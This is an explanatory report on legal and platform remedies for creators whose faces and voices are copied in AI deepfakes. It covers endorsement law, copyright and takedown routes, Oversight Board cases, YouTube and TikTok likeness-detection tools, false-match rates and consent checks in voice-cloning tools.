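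Consumer law prohibits altered footage that deceives buyers, whether or not the creator consented to the edit. Suppose a creator said a product was comfortable, and the brand redrew her mouth to make her say it cured her back pain. The Endorsement Guides give a close parallel, in which an advertiser deceptively changes a critic's words so that they no longer fairly reflect the review. The altered video would be deceptive even if the creator had signed a contract allowing any edit, because she cannot consent on behalf of the buyers. But an edit that puts her in clothes she refused to wear may not mislead anyone about the product. Most of Molly Tranchin's complaint against EBY concerns edits of this kind, so the FTC's rules would do little for her.

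The hired creator also faces some risk. Endorsers can be liable for claims they make and know, or should know, are deceptive. She did not make the claim about back pain, but if the brand runs the advertisement from her account, her followers will think she did. A prompt written objection would help show that she did not accept the claim.

An invented presenter can be lawful. In another example from the Guides, a television commercial in which two unidentified shoppers discuss a detergent is not an endorsement because the scene is obviously fictional. A synthetic presenter who reads out a supplement's ingredients is in much the same position. If she says the supplement helped her sleep, she poses as a customer who does not exist, which the testimonials rule forbids. Truth in Advertising (2022) had asked the FTC to name virtual influencers and AI-controlled avatars in the Guides, to make clear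 that they could count as endorsers. The revised Guides cover an endorser who only appears to be an individual, wording broad enough to include them.

A clear label helps more in this advertisement than in the lip-synced one, because viewers who know the woman is artificial have less reason to believe she slept better. The seller would still need evidence that the supplement helps people sleep, but would not have to ask or pay any creator. A seller that wants to avoid both FTC action and a publicity claim may find a labelled invented presenter safer than a copy of a real one.

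## Getting a copy removed from a platform

A creator who finds a copy of herself usually first wants it taken down. Consumer-protection agencies are too slow for that, so she has to persuade the platform. U.S. law gives platforms a strong reason to act on copyright notices and requests to remove intimate images. They decide most other complaints under their own rules and can usually reject them without legal risk.

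### The reporting routes

| Route | Who may file | What the filer must show | What the platform must do | How the uploader can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation report | On Meta's platforms, anyone | An account poses as somebody else | Apply its own rules | Appeal to the platform |
| Privacy complaint (YouTube's version) | Normally the person copied | She is identifiable, and the video is realistic and AI-made | Apply its own rules | Edit the video, or appeal to the platform |
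| Copyright notice | The copyright owner or her agent | The video copies her work without permission | Remove it promptly, or risk paying damages | Send a counter-notice, which normally restores the video unless the owner sues |
| Advert report | Anyone | The advertisement breaks the platform's advertising rules | Apply its own rules | Ask for another review |
| Trademark claim | The trademark owner or her agent | A confusing use of her name or logo | Follow no set procedure, but risk liability if it ignores a specific complaint | Appeal to the platform |

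An impersonation report works best against an account that poses as the creator, and does little about a single video on an account with another name. According to *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, Meta's impersonation rule covers accounts and not individual posts because people often share pictures of others without meaning to deceive anyone. The Board is an independent body that Meta set up and funds to review its moderation. Meta can act on a single fraudulent post, but only when the case reaches its specialist staff, and the example it gave the Board was the misuse of a famous person's image. A blogger shown in a fake advertisement isn't famous and has no easy way to reach those staff.

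Since 2024, YouTube has accepted privacy complaints from people about realistic AI-made videos that look or sound like them. Creators normally have to file these complaints themselves, so followers cannot do it for them. YouTube gives the uploader 48 hours to act, then considers whether viewers can identify the creator, whether a label discloses the AI, and whether the video is parody or has public-interest value. It does not promise removal. The process covers voice clones, which copyright does not, and creators can also use it against copies that YouTube's matching tool finds.

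Anyone can report an advertisement, but the platform may remove it and leave the video up. In September 2024 an AI-made video falsely showed the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário endorsing an online game. Meta took down the advertisement but left the original post up until the case reached the Oversight Board, according to BOOM's *Oversight Board Slams Meta For Letting Celebrity Deepfakes Slip Through*. A creator should therefore report both the advertisement and the post. A section 3344 claim against the platform also requires that it knew the use was unauthorised, and a written report would be evidence of that.

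A trademark claim takes preparation because platforms usually ask for a registration number. Registering a name in the US costs at least $350 per class of goods or services and typically takes about a year. The claim is suited to cases where the copier uses the creator's channel name or logo. It would not have helped Ashley Hetherington, whose face appeared on an account called Raven.

### Copyright notices

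Paige Davis's intellectual-property claim worked where thousands of ordinary reports had failed, mostly because platforms risk damages for copyright infringement. A platform that hosts an infringing video can owe the copyright owner up to $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects it from damages if, among other conditions, it removes the video promptly after a valid notice. The reviewer need not decide whether the video is AI-made, offensive or deceptive, and the creator's fame is irrelevant. No comparable law rewards a platform for acting on a complaint about the use of someone's face.

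A takedown notice must identify the original video and the copy, give the creator's contact details, and state her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. She must also swear that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner. She doesn't have to hire a lawyer or register the video first. Platforms must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and YouTube normally closes a channel after three copyright strikes within 90 days. Several notices against one account can therefore get the whole account closed. In a large network, such as the 293 accounts that copied Hetherington, the strikes can be spread too thinly for this to happen.

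The uploader can send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake and agreeing to be sued in a US federal court. The platform must then restore the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the creator tells it that she has gone to court. A counter-notice must include the uploader's name and address, which few anonymous copiers will give to win back one video. If one does, the creator can keep the video down by suing, but US law requires her to register an American video first. Registration often takes months, and the Copyright Office charges $800 extra to speed it up. A cheaper option is the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that costs $100 to use and accepts a pending registration. A claim there also keeps the video down, but the Board cannot hear claims against people who live outside the United States, and those who live inside it can opt out.

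Platforms usually give the uploader the complainant's name and sometimes her contact details. If the person copying a journalist is also harassing her, she may prefer to have an agent sign the notice.

Copyright notices work for lip-sync edits and face swaps of videos that the creator filmed herself. They also suit Ali Palmer's case, in which invented presenters recited her monologues on TikTok. Copyright covers the wording of an original monologue once she has recorded it, so a copyright notice is the one route that doesn't depend on her face, voice or name.

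Copyright is harder to use against a wholly generated scene. Emily Schuman probably owns the copyright in the selfie used to make the fake weight-loss advertisement, but the advertisement showed her in a new pose with a product in her hand. She could argue that the copier adapted her photograph. That argument weakens the more the generator changed, because nobody can own the copyright in a face. Copyright does not cover a voice clone at all, as the actors suing Lovo found.

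Many experts and journalists also don't own the footage that copiers use. A television presenter's employer normally owns it, and a podcast host often owns the recording of a guest. Someone who is impersonated then needs the owner to send the notice or authorise them to send it. A guest would save time by asking for that authorisation when she agrees to the recording, because the host may be slow to reply years later.

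### Section 230 and Karen Hepp

Courts have held platforms immune under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 even when the victim had already notified them of the material. So a creator who proves that a video defames her may still have no claim against the platform that refused to remove it.

Platforms take copyright and trademark complaints more seriously because of the exception for intellectual-property claims. Courts disagree about whether a state publicity claim counts as intellectual property. The leading case concerns Karen Hepp, a morning television presenter in Philadelphia whose position is close to that of a mid-profile creator. In 2018 colleagues told her that a photograph of her, taken in a convenience store without her knowledge, was circulating online. It appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app, which invited users to "meet and chat with single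 women near you". She sued Facebook, Reddit and the image-hosting site Imgur under Pennsylvania's publicity law.

The trial court dismissed the case, following the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property. Goldman (2021) explains in *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* that the Ninth Circuit was concerned that online services could not manage the differing laws of every state. The concern is reasonable, since New York and California alone differ on consent, knowledge and time limits.

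Hepp won her appeal in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) before the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Section 230 exempts "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and the majority read this to include state law. It saw no reason to insert the word "federal", since Congress had mentioned state law explicitly elsewhere in the same section. Facebook warned that the ruling would create uncertainty, but the majority answered that other courts had ruled the same way more than a decade earlier with no sign of disarray. *Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023) lists two of these rulings, from federal trial courts in New Hampshire and New York. One of the three judges dissented and sided with the Ninth Circuit.

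The Third Circuit has the better reading of the text, but its ruling is less useful to other creators than it looks. The court decided only that Section 230 did not block Hepp's claim, not whether Facebook had violated her rights. It emphasised that her endorsement had commercial value. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster’s Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed*, it also left open whether the exception covers other states' publicity laws, or plaintiffs without an established market value. Section 230 could therefore still block a claim by a reporter who has never sold an endorsement.

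The choice of court is another obstacle. Hepp's claims against Reddit and Imgur failed because neither company was based in Pennsylvania and their business there had nothing to do with her photograph. Facebook did not contest the court's authority. Meta's and YouTube's terms of service send most users' disputes to California courts, and the federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit's rule. A creator in New Jersey who has accepted those terms may have to argue under that less favourable rule.

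### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since 19 May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

The person shown, or somebody she authorises, files the request. It must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she did not consent and her contact details. A platform that fails to comply can face a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). She cannot sue under the Act, but she can complain on a website that the FTC opened on the day enforcement began. The week before, the agency wrote to 15 major companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Google's owner Alphabet, to remind them of the deadline.

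The uploader cannot file a counter-notice. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. Removal is therefore the safer choice for the platform whenever a reviewer is unsure. This helps victims, but someone could abuse the procedure to suppress a lawful photograph, and the uploader could then appeal only through the platform's own process.

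The Act would help with some of the sexual deepfakes of journalists that RSF documented. It would not help with the copies of Schuman, Hetherington or Hepp, which contain no nudity or sexual conduct, and it does not cover a voice clone without pictures. It also covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image, so it may not cover a crude sexual image made to humiliate a reporter, not to fool anyone.

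The NO FAKES bill would extend a removal duty to other copies.

### Notices in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to every kind of illegal content, so a European creator can rely less on copyright. A notice must explain why the video is illegal and give its exact location, along with the filer's name and email address. If the explanation would let a careful reviewer see that the video is illegal without detailed legal analysis, the platform counts as knowing about the video and can lose its protection from liability by leaving it up.

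The platform must confirm receipt of the notice, decide without undue delay, and give its reasons to an uploader whose video it removes. The uploader or the person who sent the notice can challenge the decision free of charge through the platform's own complaint system. They can then go to a certified dispute body, which usually costs them little or nothing, but its decision does not bind the platform. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

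A German creator can cite a 1907 statute that generally requires consent before anyone publishes a person's picture. In countries without such a direct rule, a creator may have to rely on data protection or defamation law, and a reviewer can more easily say that the copy is not obviously illegal.

### A professor on TikTok

On 11 August 2025 a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. He has no account there, but one called @better_healthy_life had altered footage of him speaking at a conference and to a parliamentary committee so that he seemed to discuss the menopause and recommend supplements from Wellness Nest, a company that says it has no connection with the accounts. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes what happened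 when he tried to have the videos removed.

Taylor-Robinson's university reported the videos to TikTok, which replied that it had found no violation. He and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but it only limited their visibility. The Health Foundation, a charity, contacted Full Fact on his behalf, and TikTok banned the account after Full Fact emailed it on 24 September. By then, 44 days after the colleague's email, the most popular video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error. Taylor-Robinson called the process "a faff", according to eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation*.

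He could not easily have sent a copyright notice, because he had not filmed the conference or the committee hearing. He did have a university communications team and a charity willing to help, which most freelance reporters don't have. The same account had also posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of England's public health agency. Selbie doesn't use social media and learned of them only when Full Fact contacted him.

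### The Oversight Board's 2026 decisions

A Facebook video posted in November 2025 appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another person reported it, and both appealed when it stayed up. No human at Meta reviewed the video at either stage, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* reports that Meta cited the video's low engagement and "satirical" nature. On 17 September 2026, ten months after the upload, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

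The Board's reasoning offers little help to other people in the councillor's position. A majority found that the video was hate speech against refugees. Otherwise, most members would have required only a "High Risk AI" label. The bullying rules did not help her either, because Meta gives public figures less protection than private individuals. If the copier had made her praise a property developer, the video would probably have stayed up. A journalist or influencer whom Meta treats as a public figure could face the same result. One minority of the Board would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta seldom applies AI labels.

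The Board issued another decision that day about a young campaigner. A news outlet had interviewed her about women's health education, and somebody altered the interview so that she appeared to claim an official health post and give diet advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that Meta had left the video up because its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery does not cover the "fabrication or misrepresentation of a person's actions or conduct". This is a large gap, since most deepfakes of creators show fabricated conduct. Meta said it would comply within seven days and act on identical posts where it could.

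The Oversight Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It made nine recommendations across the two cases. Among other requests, it asked Meta to prioritize reported AI content (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally*). Meta had 60 days to respond but doesn't have to adopt the recommendations.

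The Board's June decision deals with who may complain. An Instagram user had posted a sexualised AI video of a woman who had already closed her account. A friend of hers reported it and appealed, and again no human reviewed the case. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself, but that it generally cannot check whether other people speak for a victim. The Board suggested that users could name trusted friends or relatives in advance to report for them. This would address Meta's fair concern about false reports, and would also suit creators who have a manager or sibling willing to report for them.

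### Does press attention work better than complaints?

Platforms appear to respond to reporters more readily than to the people copied, and several cases fit that pattern.

| Copy | Result of ordinary complaints | Later event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Taylor-Robinson, TikTok | One rejection, then limited visibility | Email from Full Fact | TikTok banned the account |
| Ali Palmer's monologues, TikTok | None | NPR story | Labels, no known removal |
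| Hetherington and others, TikTok | Unknown | Published study and press coverage | TikTok removed accounts the day after the study |
| Doctors and other experts, Facebook and Instagram | Unknown | Full Fact contacted Meta | No visible action by 5 December 2025 |
| Scottish councillor, Facebook | No human review | Oversight Board took the case | Meta kept the video up until the Board ordered removal |
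| Paige Davis | Thousands of rejections | Intellectual-property claim | Removal |

Meta also accepts media reports as one of the signals that a person did not consent to an intimate image. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* compared two AI-made nude images in 2024, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian public figure. Because of press coverage, Meta had already put the American image in a bank of pictures that its software removes automatically. A user reported the Indian image, but Meta closed the report after 48 hours without reviewing it, and added the image to the bank only after the Board asked why it was missing. The two women may also have differed in fame, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of press coverage, but it does show that the media signal is of little use to someone the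 press doesn't cover.

Press attention does not always get a video removed. When Full Fact asked four companies about fake experts, TikTok removed the posts in question, YouTube added labels, and X had not replied by publication. Meta took no action that Full Fact could see, although Full Fact is one of Meta's fact-checking partners. In the Oversight Board's three 2026 cases, Meta also kept the videos up after the Board had taken an interest. Outside attention seems to get a person to look at the video and apply the platform's rules. TikTok's rules already prohibited the fake professor, so it was removed, but Meta's rules did not clearly prohibit the fake councillor, so that video stayed up.

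The published cases also make complaints seem less effective than they are, because successful complaints rarely become news stories. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 valid complaints in a month and removes 9,000 of the videos within two days. Reporters hear about 20 of the other 1,000 and write to the platform, which removes all 20. In every published case, a complaint would have failed and a reporter would have succeeded, even though complaints had removed 450 times as many videos. The real success rate could be far lower than 90 per cent, but more news stories wouldn't be enough to estimate it.

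To settle whether press attention gets copies removed, a platform would have to publish an anonymised record of every complaint about a copied person, including rejected ones. Each record would need to give the complaint route, the dates of the complaint and decision, the number of views, and whether the complainant was the person shown. It would also need to show whether a human reviewed the video, and whether and when a journalist, regulator or other outside body asked about it. Researchers could then compare videos that reporters had asked about with videos they had not, matched by age, audience and complaint history. This comparison would still be imperfect because reporters pick the most outrageous cases. A platform could do better by sending a random sample of rejected complaints to its specialist staff and publishing how many decisions they reversed. That would show how much of the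 apparent effect of press attention comes from a careful second review.

Some tools for tracking removal requests already exist. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the number of notices they receive and the median time they take to act. Larger platforms must also send their reasons for each removal or restriction to a public EU database, which records whether a notice prompted the decision. But the database leaves out videos that platforms decided to keep up, and it has no field for press enquiries. In the United States, the FTC has asked platforms to give each request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act an identifying number, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Platforms that do this could follow a request from filing to removal, but the Act covers only intimate images.

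## Face and voice matching on platforms

A creator cannot ask a platform to remove a copy she hasn't found, and most of the creators in the earlier cases found the copies by luck. Face and voice matching lets a platform search for them. The creator gives the platform a sample of her face, and software looks for it in other people's uploads. YouTube's tool, called likeness detection, is the most widely available.

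### How YouTube's tool works

To enrol, an adult opens YouTube Studio, the site's tool for managing channels, agrees to a biometric search, and submits a government ID and a short selfie video. Verification takes up to five days. The ID requirement makes it harder to enrol another person's face and use the search to attack that person's genuine videos.

YouTube makes a template from the selfie video and from images of the creator's face in her own uploads. Its software then scans each new upload once, looking for enrolled faces that appear altered or AI-made. Possible matches go into a review queue, which she can filter by views or by the size of the uploader's channel. For each match, she can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if the video reuses her footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. Her channel's managers and editors can also handle matches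 for her, so she can delegate the work without hiring a lawyer.

The queue sometimes contains genuine footage, such as clips of the creator's own videos on other channels. This wastes some of her time, but it suggests that the software can flag videos that don't look obviously synthetic. That matters for lip-sync edits like Ashley Hetherington's, which alter real footage.

A match does not guarantee removal. YouTube staff judge a privacy request under the same rules as any other privacy complaint, and they may see a still from the creator's selfie video to help them recognise her.

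Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely, according to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds:

- The person shown gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest.
- Nobody altered the content or made it with AI.
- The person named in the claim does not appear in the video.

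Labelling a video as AI-generated is not a defence against a likeness claim. But likeness claims don't count as strikes against a channel, so a copier could have a dozen videos blocked and keep uploading. Copyright strikes can get a channel closed, so a copyright request may help a creator more if the video reuses her own footage. A likeness claim also doesn't let her collect the video's advertising revenue, as a copyright owner sometimes can through Content ID, YouTube's system for matching copyrighted material.

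Rijo (2026) notes in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that YouTube has not said how long disputes take, whether a person reviews each one, or how often uploaders win. These details matter to journalists in particular, because a reporter who shows a deepfake to debunk it may have to rely on the public-interest ground.

### Who could enrol, and when

| Date | Who could use YouTube's tool |
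|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Actors and athletes in a test with the Creative Artists Agency, then a few top creators such as MrBeast |
| October 2025 | The first members of the Partner Program, whose channels earn money from YouTube |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Talent agencies and the entertainers they represent |
| May 2026 | All adult creators, in a gradual rollout |
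| December 2026 | Anyone with a YouTube account |

YouTube first offered likeness detection to people who already had agents. Journalists had to wait for the March pilot, and YouTube declined to say who was in it, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube said in *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) that celebrities could enrol even if they had no channel. Owners of small channels had to wait until the month after that announcement.

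The December change lets people enrol through the mobile app, as Bell (2026) reported on 8 December in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*. It may matter most to people who don't publish on YouTube, because the help page had required a person to own or manage a channel. That ruled out many freelance reporters and academics unless they set one up.

YouTube has published almost no results from its detection tool. It has called the number of removal requests "very small", according to *YouTube is expanding its AI deepfake detection tool to all adult users* (2026). That could mean that few people were being copied, that few had enrolled, that the software was missing copies, or that creators didn't mind most of what it found. The numbers of enrolled people and matches, and the share of requests that ended in removal, would help to separate these explanations.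 YouTube could also estimate how many copies the software misses, because it asks enrolled creators to report any they find themselves.

YouTube's likeness detection tool began with faces only. In October, Stout reported in *Made on YouTube 2026* that YouTube planned to add speaking voices by the end of 2026. The voice check is an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). It may therefore miss a cloned voice that plays over unrelated pictures. On 4 December, YouTube started rolling out a separate tool that searches for AI imitations of singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). That tool is for musical artists who opt in, so it doesn't help podcasters or radio reporters.

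### TikTok and Meta

TikTok began testing a similar tool with American creators in July 2026. Jumio, an outside verification firm, checks a live selfie and an ID. TikTok then searches AI-generated content for the creator's face and shows the creator the posts and accounts it finds (Net Influencer, *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes*). In the version for public figures that TikTok launched worldwide in November, enrollees get alerts and can report a copy directly to TikTok's security staff (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*). Most mid-profile creators have never had such direct access.

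If TikTok's tool searches only videos that the platform's systems have already identified as AI-generated, it would have missed most of the Stolen Faces network, because TikTok rarely labelled the network's lip-sync edits.

Meta uses face recognition against scams and impersonation, according to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. When it began testing the technology on advertisements in October 2024, it said software would compare faces in suspected scam ads with the profile pictures of public figures, and block the ad if the face matched and the ad was a scam. Public figures Meta includes don't have to look for copies or file reports, and the system can stop an ad before many people see it, but creators Meta leaves out get no benefit. It is unclear whether Meta included Emily Schuman, but if it did, the system failed to stop the weight-loss advertisement that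 used her face.

| | YouTube | TikTok | Meta's scam-ad matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any adult who enrols, except in some countries | Politicians and accounts with large followings | Public figures whom Meta selects |
| What it searches | Each new upload, once | AI-generated content | Ads that Meta already suspects |
| Who acts on a match | The enrolled person, then YouTube | The enrolled person, then TikTok | Meta |

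### The arithmetic of false matches

If matching software wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, the probability that a stranger's face doesn't match a particular enrolled person is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it matches none of *N* enrolled people is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that an upload wrongly matches at least one of them is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If matching software makes one false match per million comparisons and one million people are enrolled, an upload has about a 63 per cent chance of being wrongly matched to at least one of them. Both inputs are illustrative, because YouTube has not published its false-match rate or the number of people enrolled.

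The creator cares more about her own review queue, which doesn't get longer when other people enrol. The number of strangers in it depends on *p* and the number of uploads. The table assumes one million enrolled people and 10 million uploads a day, each showing one face.

| False-match rate | Chance that an upload wrongly matches someone | False matches per enrolled person per day | False matches per day in total |
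|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | 10 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 1 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The actual numbers should be lower because YouTube's software also checks for signs that a face is altered or AI-made, and most uploads are ordinary footage.

A stricter matching threshold shortens the review queue but makes the software miss more real copies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms, has found that when the threshold allows one false match per million comparisons of different people, the best algorithms miss well under 1 per cent of matches between good portrait photographs of the same person. Platforms will probably miss more, because faces in online videos are often turned away, badly lit or heavily compressed, and a generator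 may get a face slightly wrong.

The formula also assumes that false matches are equally likely for everyone. In 2019 NIST reported that many algorithms had false-match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some demographic groups than for others, with particularly high rates for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa. Algorithms have improved since then, but if such a gap remained, one creator could find 10 strangers a day in her queue while another found 100 or more.

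Human review prevents most false matches from doing harm. The enrolled person sees a match first and can usually tell at a glance when it shows a stranger. YouTube's staff have a harder job because they must compare two faces they don't know. In a 2014 experiment by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

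The first row of the table assumes 10 million false matches a day. If creators mistakenly asked YouTube to remove one in every thousand of them, they would send 10,000 requests a day. If YouTube's staff wrongly approved 14 per cent of those requests, there would be 1,400 wrongful removals a day. The creators' review would reduce the number of errors a thousandfold, and the staff's review would reduce the remainder about sevenfold. A platform that blocked every match automatically would have neither check.

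### Voices that sound alike

Voice matching is harder, at least when the speakers are trained. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (July 2026), Kato tested voice matching on 63 hours of recordings by 1,168 Japanese voice actors, mostly samples published by their agencies. Kato cut the recordings into clips of three to four seconds, made a template of each, and had software match each clip to the actor whose other clips were most similar.

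Four combined models, with a statistical step to reorder the closest candidates, still chose the wrong actor for 2.6 per cent of clips. When the software could compare a clip only with other recordings of the same actor, which is closer to real use, the error rate rose to 13 per cent. Kato calls the remaining error a floor because neither adjusting the scores nor several ways of reordering the candidates removed it. Under matched conditions, the software made roughly two to six times as many errors on the actors as on members of the public. Many trained voices sound alike, and one actor performs many characters, so two clips of the same actor can sound less alike than clips of two different actors.

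Kato then cloned 120 of the actors and searched for each clone among about 1,100 enrolled actors. With clones made by Seed-VC and a general-purpose model trained on English speech, the true actor scored above the matching threshold 68 per cent of the time. For 19 per cent of the clones, the closest match above the threshold was a different actor. A stricter threshold cut these wrongful matches to 0.3 per cent, but the true actor then passed only 14 per cent of the time. At the original threshold, a model trained on Japanese voice actors passed the true actor 82 per cent of the time and produced wrongful matches for 1.5 per cent of the clones.

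For 65 freelance actors who were not enrolled, about half of the clones matched an enrolled actor under the English-trained model, and 14 to 18 per cent did so under the specialised one. The freelancers' genuine recordings produced false matches at nearly the same rates, so the false matches came mainly from resemblance between voices. Someone reading her own script in her own voice could therefore look like a copy of a stranger. This is another reason for caution about the similarity scores in David Greene's case against Google.

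People are not a reliable check on voices either. Kato cites an experiment in which 798 regular viewers of an online performer heard the performer's voice and somebody else's, and 56 per cent thought both recordings came from the same person. The experiment was preliminary and used acted voices, but it suggests that a reviewer might uphold a false voice match.

Most podcasters use a narrower range of voices than these actors, and their uploads last much longer than four seconds, so a platform's software might make far fewer errors on them. But it would also search among far more than 1,100 people, which makes a chance resemblance more likely. Kato concludes that voice matching can support detection but should not trigger enforcement on its own. YouTube's plan to use voice as an extra layer is consistent with that. But if YouTube required both the face and the voice to match, it would miss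 lip-sync edits that gave the creator a different voice, such as those that gave the doctor Lauren Wilkin an American accent.

### What matching misses

YouTube does not scan videos uploaded before a creator enrols. If she enrols because her followers have found a copy, she has to search for that copy and any earlier ones herself and report them through the ordinary privacy or copyright forms. It is therefore better to enrol before any copies appear.

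Enrolling on one platform does not cover copies on another. The known accounts in the Stolen Faces network were on TikTok and Instagram, so YouTube's tool would not have found any of them. TikTok's tool might have found some, but only those copying creators with enough followers to qualify. Olga Loiek's copies appeared on Chinese apps that none of the three companies searches. A shared register of faces would spare creators from enrolling several times, but it would put a great deal of biometric data in one place.

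People who never enrol get no protection. Duncan Selbie, the former public health official copied on TikTok, doesn't use social media and would have had no reason to sign up. Copiers who can use anyone's footage, like the operators of the Stolen Faces network, can also target people who haven't enrolled.

Face matching also fails when the copier has replaced the creator's face, as happened to Paige Davis. The copier could dispute a likeness claim by arguing that she did not appear in the video. Software that recognised her original footage would be more useful to Davis than face matching.

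The tool works best against new copies that keep the creator's face. If somebody posted Andrei Jikh's six reels on YouTube after he had enrolled, the software could put all six in his queue, along with a seventh that had a new script. The fingerprinting that the NO FAKES bill requires would probably miss the seventh.

### What a creator gives up by enrolling

YouTube keeps the selfie video, the creator's full legal name and her template for up to three years after she last signs in, and deletes them if she turns the tool off. Details from her ID stay in a separate payments profile until she deletes them. YouTube says it doesn't use enrolment data to train its generative AI models without consent, and she can refuse to let it use her templates to improve the matching software. YouTube also has to scan every other face in each new upload, including children's, but says it discards those scans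 immediately. TikTok says it doesn't keep ID documents and uses face data only for matching.

TechRadar reported that creators have objected to the ID requirement. Privacy advocates have warned that the tool could make it normal to give biometric data to large technology companies, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). That concern extends beyond individual creators, because people who can be copied easily have little choice but to enrol.

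A working influencer's face is already in hundreds of public videos, so YouTube learns little from the face template that it could not get from her channel. The added risk comes from the verified link between her face, her legal name and her ID. A thief could use those records to impersonate her elsewhere, and she could not change her face as she would a stolen password. But a creator who earns money from YouTube has usually already given Google her legal name and tax details, so for her the extra risk is probably worth taking.

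The decision is harder for a journalist who publishes under a pseudonym. YouTube automatically puts her legal name into removal requests and can show it to other people who manage the channel. An uploader who receives a likeness claim can see who filed it and whose likeness the software found, but it is not clear whether the uploader sees the legal name or the channel's name. Until YouTube clarifies this, it is safer for her to have someone else file the claim, as with a copyright notice.

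## Consent checks in cloning tools

In a consent check, the company that runs a cloning tool asks for proof that the person in the footage or recording has agreed to be cloned. This happens earlier than a platform's face and voice matching, which begins only after someone has uploaded a copy.

Consent checks suit people who aren't famous, because the company doesn't need to know who they are. The company only compares the person at the microphone or camera with the person in the sample, and the tool should refuse if the creator isn't there to agree. She doesn't have to sign up for anything or even know that the tool exists. A blocklist, by contrast, protects only the names on it, and YouTube's matching protects only people who have enrolled.

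### From a ticked box to an identity document

The simplest check is a box that customers tick to confirm they have the right to copy a voice or face. It takes a second, but it doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie. A stored record of a false declaration would still help a creator prove that the copier knew the use was unauthorised, which both California's section 3344 and the NO FAKES bill require.

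Some tools instead ask the customer for a recording of the person agreeing. An honest customer has to request this from the person, which may take a few days, but the person can record it whenever they like. The company then has to check that the speaker is the person in the footage, that the recording is genuine and that it concerns this project. Without these checks, the recording is little better evidence of consent than a ticked box.

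A cloning tool can check consent more reliably by asking for a live reading. It displays a newly chosen sentence, which the speaker reads into a microphone. Software then checks that the words match the sentence and the voice matches the samples submitted for cloning. An old recording or a stranger's voice would fail, so the main gap is synthetic speech good enough to pass for a live speaker.

Honest customers now need the speaker to be present, which rules out some good uses. Someone who has lost her voice to illness and wants to rebuild it from old recordings can't read the sentence. Other people fail for trivial reasons. ElevenLabs, a large voice-cloning company, requires a reading for its "professional" clones. According to its help page *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, the speaking style and microphone sound should be similar to those of the uploaded audio,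 so a podcaster who uploaded studio recordings could easily fail when reading into a laptop. Customers who use up their attempts can wait 24 hours or contact support, according to the same page. Customers can also submit documents for a manual check, a process described in ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification*.

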